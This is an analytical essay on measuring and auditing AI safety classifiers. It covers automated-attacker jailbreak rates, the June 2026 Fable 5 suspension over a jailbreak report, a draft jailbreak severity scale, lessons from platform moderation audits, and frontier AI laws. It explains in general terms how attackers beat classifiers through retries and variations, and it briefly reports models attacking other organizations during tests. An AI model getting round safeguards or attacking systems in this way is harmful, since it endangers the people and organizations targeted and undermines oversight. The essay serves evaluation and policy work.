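Anthropic's automated attacker is the closest thing to a standard measure of the effort needed to get past safeguards. The attacker is a language model without safeguards. It can call the model under test a limited number of times, gets a signal when it is blocked, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An automatic test checks whether it reached its goal. With the same limit, the same attacker succeeded about ten times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, which is good evidence that Fable 5's new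 safeguards are harder to beat.

The 5.4% depends on the limit of 400 turns. If every block of 400 turns gave the attacker an independent 5.4% chance, an attacker with 4,000 turns would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.946^10). The real figure would probably be lower, because attackers would succeed early on the easy tasks and the remaining tasks would be harder. Most of the tasks were also simple, and Anthropic reported no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex ones.

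Scores from different versions of the test can't be compared. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the model that checks for cheating and reran the test on four models. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. That comparison is sound because Anthropic tested the older models again, but a reader who compared the new scores with June's 5.4% could easily see an improvement or a decline that never happened.

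An auditor could also measure how quickly the developer reacts, which the results of these tests don't include. Suppose a red team using ordinary accounts needs 40 hours to build a working jailbreak, but the developer suspends the team's accounts after 30. The safeguards as a whole have worked, even though the classifiers would eventually have failed. If the developer instead notices three weeks after the jailbreak is built, attackers would have had that long to use it. The auditor can measure reaction time only if the staff who watch for misuse don't know about the test.

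A useful report would therefore state the testers' skill and access, the hours spent, the number of attempts, the exact version of the safeguards, the tasks, the definition of success, and the time to detection. The version matters because two teams in the table attacked Fable 5's safeguards with a different model behind them. The main model's own refusals are part of the defense, and a stronger model may also be more useful to an attacker who gets past the classifiers.

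### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government responded to a single jailbreak report by barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect at once and included foreign nationals who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

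According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic later said the Amazon researchers had reported that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

There are two very different accounts of what the researchers found. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If so, Fable 5's safeguards had failed at their main purpose.

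Anthropic bases its claim that this was routine defensive work on its own tests of other models. Many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models.

Several outsiders tended to agree with Anthropic. The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that the research wasn't geared toward offensive purposes. CyberScoop quoted experts who said that nobody had shown they could access the dangerous new abilities that worried officials. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is true of almost any jailbreak, and the harm depends on what the adversaries would gain.

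Independent testers who had the Amazon report could have answered much of this within days. They would first repeat the technique on Fable 5 to confirm that it worked. Then they would run the same tasks on weaker models to check Anthropic's claim that the findings gave attackers nothing new. Finally, they would try the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Success on those tasks would support the government's account, while failure after a serious effort would support Anthropic's.

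Nobody is known to have published such a test. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, trained a new classifier, and tested the result. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The main evidence of outside approval for the safeguards is Anthropic's report that CAISI found both the old and the new ones "extraordinarily strong". CyberScoop's report on the stress test relied on Anthropic's account. CAISI has made no known public statement about the safeguards. One possible reason, according to Transformer, is that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June.

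The closest thing to a government statement is a post on X by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The post confirms that officials approved the model's return, but it includes no test results and does not assess how strong the safeguards are.

Anthropic may well have reported CAISI's view accurately, since misquoting the agency that had just tested its product would be odd. But readers can't tell how long CAISI tested, what it tried or what it compared the safeguards with. In a May release, CAISI mentioned more than 40 evaluations and said that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Those tests measure what a model can do, and experience with them doesn't necessarily help in judging safeguards.

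If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the weakness that led to the suspension was presumably minor, as Anthropic maintains. In that case, the government removed a product from the market over a finding its own experts didn't consider serious. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, and that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

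### What "over 99%" leaves open

Anthropic wrote that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it said, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quoted the figure correctly, but CyberScoop printed it as 99.9%.

The difference matters because attackers can retry. If 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is 9.5%. Suspending accounts after repeated blocks would lower both chances, so the risk from repeated attempts depends on more than the block rate per attempt.

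Anthropic didn't state in its announcement how many attempts the figure is based on. To support "over 99%" with 95% confidence, a tester would need at least 299 attempts if none got through, and more if any did. As with the recall test for Fable 5.1, it also matters whether the attempts were close copies of the classifier's training examples.

The figure covers one technique, which Anthropic itself considers nearly harmless, whereas recall covers all harmful requests. A classifier could block that technique every time and still miss a new one that reaches the same vulnerabilities. A developer can also reach 99% on almost any technique by blocking everything that resembles it, so the figure should be reported with a false-positive rate. Anthropic published no such rate, and the drop in Mercor's fault-diagnosis scores that July is the best public hint of how much legitimate work the classifier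 blocks.

An auditor could check the fix in about a week. Once Anthropic had frozen the new classifier, Amazon's researchers would write new variations of their technique and try other ways to get the same results. The auditor would record how many attempts got through, how many hours each success took and whether the output would help an attacker. It would also run a fixed set of harmless coding tasks through the old and new classifiers. If 99% of the new variations failed and the researchers found no other way to get the same results, that would be much stronger evidence for the fix than the published figure.

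### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trivial trick to a complete failure of the safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Without an agreed definition, outsiders couldn't settle the argument.

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

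| Axis | Question | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | 0 if it adds nothing, 4 if it produces expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack does it work on? | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | High if the model does most of the work |
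| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret, full marks if it is public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the scores on the other axes. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

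Judged on this scale, the dispute over the Amazon report is mainly about how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, which would put capability gain close to zero and the finding at CJS-0 or a little above. If the workaround opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities, capability gain and breadth would both be high. Testers can measure what the jailbreak adds by giving weaker models the same tasks.

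A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is scored. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes trends hard to interpret. Around the launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release similarly capable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. Once one of them does, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will drop to CJS-0 even if Fable 5's safeguards haven't improved. A developer reporting fewer severe jailbreaks should therefore publish the names of the comparison tools and the date as well as the level.

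Adding up the scores also hides differences between jailbreaks. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability has the same total as one that scores 1, 2, 1 and 1. The first might help an expert carry out one devastating attack, while the second is a nuisance that can be applied widely. Publishing the four scores separately would solve this.

Choosing who does the scoring is harder, because developers have an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of their own models and several of the judgments are subjective, such as how much a technique would speed up an expert. An auditor could have two outside experts score a sample of reports without seeing the developer's scores, then publish how often they agreed, as it would for labels on blocked sessions.

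Anthropic already uses the scale's terms in its reporting. In its system card for Fable 5.1, it reports finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The card's example of a critical jailbreak is a universal one that is easy to find and turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to build might not count as critical, and the statement doesn't cover jailbreaks one level below critical.

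A count of reports at every level would be more useful, as long as the developer also published how much effort went into finding them. Doubling the bounty will probably bring in more reports, and ending it could soon bring the count to zero, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

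## What happened when online platforms' self-reported figures were audited?

Online platforms such as Facebook run automated filters, measure how well those filters work and publish the results, much as AI developers do. Outsiders have been checking some of these figures since 2018, which makes platforms the closest precedent for an audit of AI safeguards. A group of academics did the first review, an accounting firm did a later one, and European law now requires yearly audits of the largest platforms.

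### Facebook's advisory group

Facebook regularly publishes a Community Standards Enforcement Report about the posts and accounts it acts on for breaking its rules. In 2018 it set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess the report's figures. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) lists seven members, all academics. Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they began, so the payment couldn't depend on their conclusions.

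The group examined three figures. Prevalence is the share of all content views that were of rule-breaking content. Actioned content is the number of items Facebook acted on, for example by removing them or covering them with a warning. The proactive rate is the share of those items that Facebook found before any user reported them.

Plumb (2019) summarized the findings for Facebook in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The group considered the three figures reasonable and compared prevalence to the way police measure crime. It also thought Facebook's checks on the accuracy of its reviews were well designed, "if executed as described".

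The members reviewed the definitions but not the calculations, so they couldn't confirm that last condition. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), they could question engineers and see detailed breakdowns of the counts, but had no access to user data and didn't audit the data behind the figures.

That review still exposed gaps that a recount would have missed. The first of the group's 15 recommendations was to publish accuracy rates. Facebook replied that reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break its rules, which makes an error hard to define. An auditor would face the same problem when two experts disagree about whether an AI session should have been blocked.

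Another recommendation was to report actioned content as a share of all rule-breaking content, which would approximate recall. Facebook couldn't calculate this from its existing figures because it counted actions in posts and prevalence in views. A small number of posts get most of the views, so an estimate of the number of rule-breaking posts from a sample of views would be very uncertain. Facebook said this measure would need a separate labeling effort, and it prioritized other recommendations.

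### EY's opinion on Meta's figures

In August 2020, Facebook committed to an outside audit of its Community Standards Enforcement Report (Sarang, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, 2020). It chose EY, one of the four largest accounting firms. According to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), EY tested the figures between October 2021 and March 2022. Meta published the results, which covered a single quarter, in May 2022, 21 months after the commitment.

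EY's opinion covers Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2021. By then, Meta's report had added figures for content that users appealed and content that Meta restored, and it covered up to 14 policy areas, such as hate speech and spam. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Sarang describes how EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned the staff responsible.

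EY also examined Meta's controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the figures. For example, Meta calculates its figures at least twice, once in its measurement system and once with separate scripts, and investigates any difference above 0.1% (Meta, 2022). If an AI developer applied that rule to the 40,000 blocked sessions in the invented month, it would investigate any difference above 40.

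Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) includes EY's opinion. Meta claimed that it had suitable controls and had calculated the figures according to its stated criteria. EY concluded with reasonable assurance that these claims were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

EY gave no opinion on Meta's policies, or on whether Meta had identified and labeled rule-breaking content correctly. The number of items Meta acted on could therefore have been fairly stated even if reviewers had wrongly labeled many harmless jokes as hate speech.

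Meta's claim refers to calculation criteria "included as an appendix", but EY expressly gave no opinion on the document's only appendix, which describes how Meta calculates each figure. Readers have to trust that the description matches what EY checked.

### Correctly calculated, but is it the right figure?

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech that quarter was 95.9%. The rate covers only content Facebook acted on, so it doesn't mean that Facebook caught 95.9% of all hate speech.

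Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech and found about 16.7 million of them before any user reported them, a proactive rate of 95.9%. It would have acted on 87% of the hate speech on the platform if there had been 20 million pieces in total, but only about 10% if there had been 170 million. The proactive rate would be the same in either case, and EY could have certified it.

Facebook's proactive rate can rise even when enforcement gets worse. If users had stopped reporting hate speech and Facebook hadn't found those posts itself, it would have missed about 700,000 more pieces of hate speech, but the rate would have risen to 100%.

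Meta's counting rules can make its figures similarly misleading, even when the company follows them perfectly. When Facebook removes a post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post, while Instagram counts one. The totals also exclude content that Meta blocks before it is posted, so catching content earlier can make enforcement appear to fall. Both rules are in the appendix.

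None of the five figures measures wrong removals. Facebook restored 293,000 pieces of hate speech content that quarter, equal to 1.7% of the number it acted on, but many people never appeal a wrong decision, and Meta warns against using appeals to measure accuracy. On the day it published EY's opinion, Meta committed to reporting the accuracy of its enforcement decisions. The advisory group had put accuracy rates first on its list three years earlier.

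I think these two reviews happened in the right order. The academics first examined whether Facebook was publishing the right figures, and EY then checked whether Meta had calculated them correctly. If EY's had been the only review, nobody outside the company would have formally pointed out that the accuracy rate was missing.

### Yearly audits under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU must also report twice a year, include accuracy rates for each official EU language, and pay for an independent audit every year (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*).

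An auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result or stay for more than ten years in a row. For each legal duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" with reasonable assurance. A platform that doesn't receive a fully positive opinion must set out its response within a month.

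The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of them with adverse or qualified opinions. According to Zornetta's analysis, auditors found three platforms non-compliant with the basic duty to publish a transparency report and three partly compliant, and couldn't reach a conclusion on a seventh. The table gives the findings most relevant to AI safeguards.

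| Platform | Auditor | Problem with the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Deloitte | Applying Zalando's own methods to its internal data gave different numbers |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | No documented list of the steps and systems that produce the figures, so no conclusion |
| X | FTI Consulting | No error rates for automated moderation |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | Wrong number of government orders, no accuracy rates for five EU languages |
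| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Miscalculated figures on moderators in two reports, no accuracy by language |
| YouTube | EY | No accuracy by language, some counts combined with those of other Google services |
| Amazon | KPMG | Accuracy broken down by store instead of by language |

The Zalando audit is the clearest argument for having auditors recalculate platforms' figures. The auditor repeated the company's own calculation, without disputing its definitions or relabeling any posts, and got different numbers, even though the law requires accurate reports and penalizes false ones.

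The Meta result shows that an old audit opinion is weak evidence that new figures are accurate. EY had approved Meta's controls as of December 2021, but by October 2023 the company was publishing miscalculated figures on its moderators. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the 2022 assessment didn't cover those figures. Still, a reader who remembered only that "EY audited Meta's numbers" would have been misled about the moderator figures.

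The second round of audit reports appeared in late November 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, and that transparency reporting improved but still had gaps. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has some interest in showing that the system works.

Nineteen of the 23 platforms and search engines in KPMG's analysis received a negative overall opinion. This is mostly because, under the rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 70 applicable duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have about a 99% chance of a negative opinion (1 − 0.94^70). An AI audit that covers several safeguard figures should therefore give a separate conclusion on each.

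### How far the auditors differed

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out all but two of the first-round audits. Most audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts, but those of X and Wikipedia did not. Some auditors tested samples of a platform's decisions, some tested its internal procedures, and others did both. The reporting periods also differed. Zornetta concludes that comparing platforms is virtually impossible.

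The law doesn't define a material error or set sample sizes. Large accounting firms had warned the European Commission that leaving the criteria to auditors would make results less comparable and could weaken the auditors' independence.

In the first round of DSA audits, FTI Consulting found X non-compliant on nine duties. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes how X then replaced FTI with BDO. According to KPMG, X had no negative conclusions on any individual duty in the second round. X may have fixed its problems, or BDO may have been more lenient, but the results can't show which because the two audits didn't use a common method.

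FTI, by some accounts the strictest auditor in the first round, missed a discrepancy in X's figures that outsiders found. The DSA requires platforms to send each moderation decision to a public database in a standard format that includes the type of violation, the action taken and the method of detection. X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms of service, but the database contained no decisions in which X reported using automated means. FTI still found X fully compliant with the duty to submit its decisions.

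Zornetta found that few auditors systematically compared the database with the transparency reports. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) develops a method for making this comparison with Instagram's records. The method doesn't require access to the company's systems, but a match wouldn't prove that either source is accurate.

### What researchers criticize

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that several auditors had skipped the duties the Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook. It argued that it couldn't gather enough evidence for an opinion because the investigations might produce contrary evidence. Holznagel sees no legal basis for this and points out that FTI audited X's handling of risk despite an open investigation.

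EY's caution is understandable, since a regulator might later contradict its opinion. But an AI auditor that did the same in June 2026 could have declined to assess Fable 5's safeguards when the government and customers most needed an assessment.

He also criticizes the criteria. For its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied them from the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. The law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. EY had agreed with Meta not to give legal interpretations, so it checked Facebook against a threshold that Facebook had chosen. The audit did at least make the threshold public, so others can criticize it.

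Testing was often limited too. EY reported inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content. Holznagel contrasts this with an evaluation under an earlier German law. Testers in that evaluation sent platforms many complaints and observed what happened, much as auditors of an AI model might plant requests.

His most important criticism for AI safeguards is that EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. A similar statement in an AI audit would exclude the safety classifier. The auditor could confirm that the classifier blocked 4.0% of sessions but would not have checked whether it was working as intended.

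### What transfers to AI safeguards

LinkedIn's auditor couldn't verify the company's figures because nobody had documented how LinkedIn produced them. The most useful lesson for an AI developer, and the easiest to apply, is to document this process. The developer can list every step between a classifier's decision and the published rate, with the software and staff responsible for each. It could also copy Meta's practice of calculating each figure twice before publication.

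A developer could publish an equivalent of the DSA database, with a record of each block that gives the date, product surface, restricted area and classifier version, but no conversation text. Outsiders could then do part of the recount by adding up the blocks and comparing them with the published totals. The developer's version would first need to fix the DSA database's weaknesses. The DSA database has no way to update a decision or record the result of an appeal, and its categories often don't match the ones platforms use internally.

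AI conversations are much harder to relabel than posts. Many posts stay online, so an auditor or researcher can judge them months later. EY was still testing three months after the quarter ended, which would be too late for most Fable 5 conversations because Anthropic deletes them after 30 days.

The tolerable number of misses also differs. Meta reported the prevalence of terrorist propaganda on Facebook only as "at most 0.05%" because violations were too rare for a more precise estimate. Applied to the 960,000 sessions that passed without a block in the invented month, the same limit would allow 480 misses, which might be acceptable for spam but not for help with a pathogen.

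Platforms also have bystanders who can report content that filters miss. Users were the first to report about 41% of the bullying and harassment that Facebook acted on in the quarter EY examined. But someone who gets help with an attack from an AI model is usually the only person who sees the answer, and has good reason not to report it. An AI auditor therefore can't count on user reports to reveal harmful answers that the safeguards missed.

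## What does the law require, and which public bodies can check?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to publish a block rate, a false-positive rate or recall. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report error rates, but the EU hasn't extended that duty to the safety classifiers of AI models. The AI laws mostly require developers to describe their models' risks and how they address those risks, and the developers choose how to measure success.

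| Regime | What must developers report about safeguards? | To whom? | How often? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | How well the safeguards work, in a report on each high-risk model | EU AI Office | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public | Framework reviewed yearly, summaries at each release | No audit, but the attorney general can sue |
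| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | The public | Much the same as California | No audit, but the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Much the same, plus an audit report | The public, a state agency and the attorney general | Audit every year | An auditor the developer hires |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (from January 2027) | Nothing | Nobody | Never | State-approved auditors, if a developer chooses to hire one |
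| White House Accord (September 2026) | Nothing enforceable | Nobody with a legal right to it | No binding schedule | An outside auditor, by voluntary commitment |

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring developers to measure recall, because those that sign it have to test how far someone could get around their safeguards. None of these laws requires similar testing for false positives, so a developer could comply with all of them while blocking half of its customers' harmless requests. The laws probably omit this testing because they deal with catastrophic or large-scale risk, and a biologist who gets an answer from Opus instead of Fable 5 is only inconvenienced.

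### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable or influential enough to cause large-scale harm. Fable 5 almost certainly qualifies. According to the European Commission, developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. The Act sets no minimum score for any of these duties.

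The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains some of the law's requirements in more detail. Signing is voluntary, and developers that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers give the AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It has to draw on tests of whether the safeguards work as planned and how easily someone could circumvent them, but the developer picks the measure. One company could report the share of harmful test requests its classifiers blocked, while another could report how many hours a red team needed to break its classifiers. The AI Office couldn't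 easily tell from these reports which company had the stronger safeguards.

The developer has to update the report when something seriously weakens its case that the risk is acceptable. For its most capable models, it also has to send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is about to replace it. Loosening a classifier could well trigger an early update, but tightening one probably wouldn't, even if it blocked many more honest programmers, as Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier did in July.

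The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Neither the Act nor the Code gives customers a right to know the fallback rate for biology.

The Code also requires outside evaluators to test models, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip this if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception depends on what "qualified" means, and the AI Office was still working on that a year after the Code came out. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, tentatively in July, on how independent and how skilled these evaluators should be.

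### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases.

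The European Commission's AI Office normally starts by requesting documents. If the answers aren't good enough, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For an evaluation, it can require access through the API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

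The AI Office can request any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. Nobody has yet tested whether this power extends to a month of classifier logs. A developer that cited a recall figure in its model report would struggle to argue that the records behind it were irrelevant. The Office would find it harder to obtain the records behind a fallback rate that appears only in a marketing post, because the Act doesn't require one.

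The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received requests. Some questions covered independent external evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. An answer about monitoring could easily include block rates, but the Commission isn't known to have published any answers.

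In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Brussels had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organizations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had found no violation so far, and that experts doubted whether the AI Act covers tests before a model goes on sale. That doubt wouldn't apply to the safeguards of a model already on sale in the EU. Fable 5, released in June 2026, doesn't get the extra time to comply that the Act gives models released before August 2025.

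### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, they must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from their internal use of models.

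New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the public must largely trust the summaries.

Incident reports won't reveal much about what safeguards miss. In California and Illinois, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or very large financial damage, unless the model deceived its developer in a dangerous way. A universal jailbreak that nobody had yet used to cause such harm wouldn't count, and neither would the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

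In September 2026, California added two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 what an auditor must do to become an approved "independent verification organization". Applicants must submit the metrics and methods they plan to use, and approved organizations report once a year on their standards and funding. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to a news report by Ramos.

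A developer doesn't have to hire any of these auditors. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states this, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. Lawmakers also removed much of the incentive to take part. An early draft would have given developers of certified models a defense against lawsuits, and a later one would have required courts to presume they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

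The August amendments also dropped a plan for the state to write minimum safety standards. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed this but still called a state system for approving auditors premature. The objection has some merit, because California could approve auditors before anyone has agreed on what they should measure. But the law requires the agency to convene safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify standards. If that group agreed on definitions of a session and a block, auditors elsewhere could use them too.

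### What the Illinois audit would cover

Illinois is the only US state that requires an independent audit. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year from January 2028. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require on-site work and forbid notes or copies.

The auditor must describe its methods, assess the developer's internal controls and report any significant departures from the law. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, below the EU's 3%.

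The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The framework must explain how the developer reduces catastrophic risk and how it uses outsiders to judge whether its measures work. If a developer wrote that it would measure recall every quarter, the auditor would check whether it did, and the developer would break the law if it didn't. The auditor would have little to check if the developer wrote only that it "regularly reviews" its classifiers. Facebook's auditor had the same difficulty under the Digital Services Act when it had to use a threshold Facebook had chosen.

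A ban on misleading statements could also apply to published figures. Developers must not make materially false claims about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the auditor has to check compliance with this rule too. Suppose a developer reports that blocks occur in 4% of sessions when the true rate is 8%. The auditor would have to decide whether a block rate is a claim about catastrophic risk, since most blocks stop harmless requests. Even if it is, the developer would not have broken the rule if it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A false claim that a classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons would be a much clearer violation.

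The law's definition of catastrophic risk could exclude much of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do. It covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs Fable 5 through an attack step by step is overseeing it, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that the law doesn't cover this kind of misuse. The definition fits biological misuse better, because expert-level help with making a biological weapon counts whether or not a human is in charge. In both areas, the harm from a single incident must be more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

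The reporting rules also may not cover changes to a classifier. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and its own framework explains what counts as substantial. An update like Anthropic's August change to the biology classifier could greatly alter the fallback rate for biologists without requiring a new report.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. That's a welcome sign, but a company gives up less by accepting an audit against its own framework than one against fixed standards.

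### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor hired under the accord could check a fallback rate, but a company would not break the law by failing to hire one.

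Federal law may eventually require more. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, would require independent audits, incident reports and regular risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the bill.

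The bill came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organizations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), audits would take place twice a year, and states couldn't enforce their own laws on AI development for three years. If such a freeze covered Illinois, it could remove the only enacted audit requirement before the first audit took place. Illinois has prepared for a less drastic outcome, in which developers could follow a federal law with equivalent audit requirements instead of the state's.

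Anthropic has proposed its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that, under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

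Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last limit because it lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June. The proposal would have forced the government to present its evidence to a judge. But the threshold is so high that almost any dispute about safeguards would fall short of it, even one about a badly wrong recall figure.

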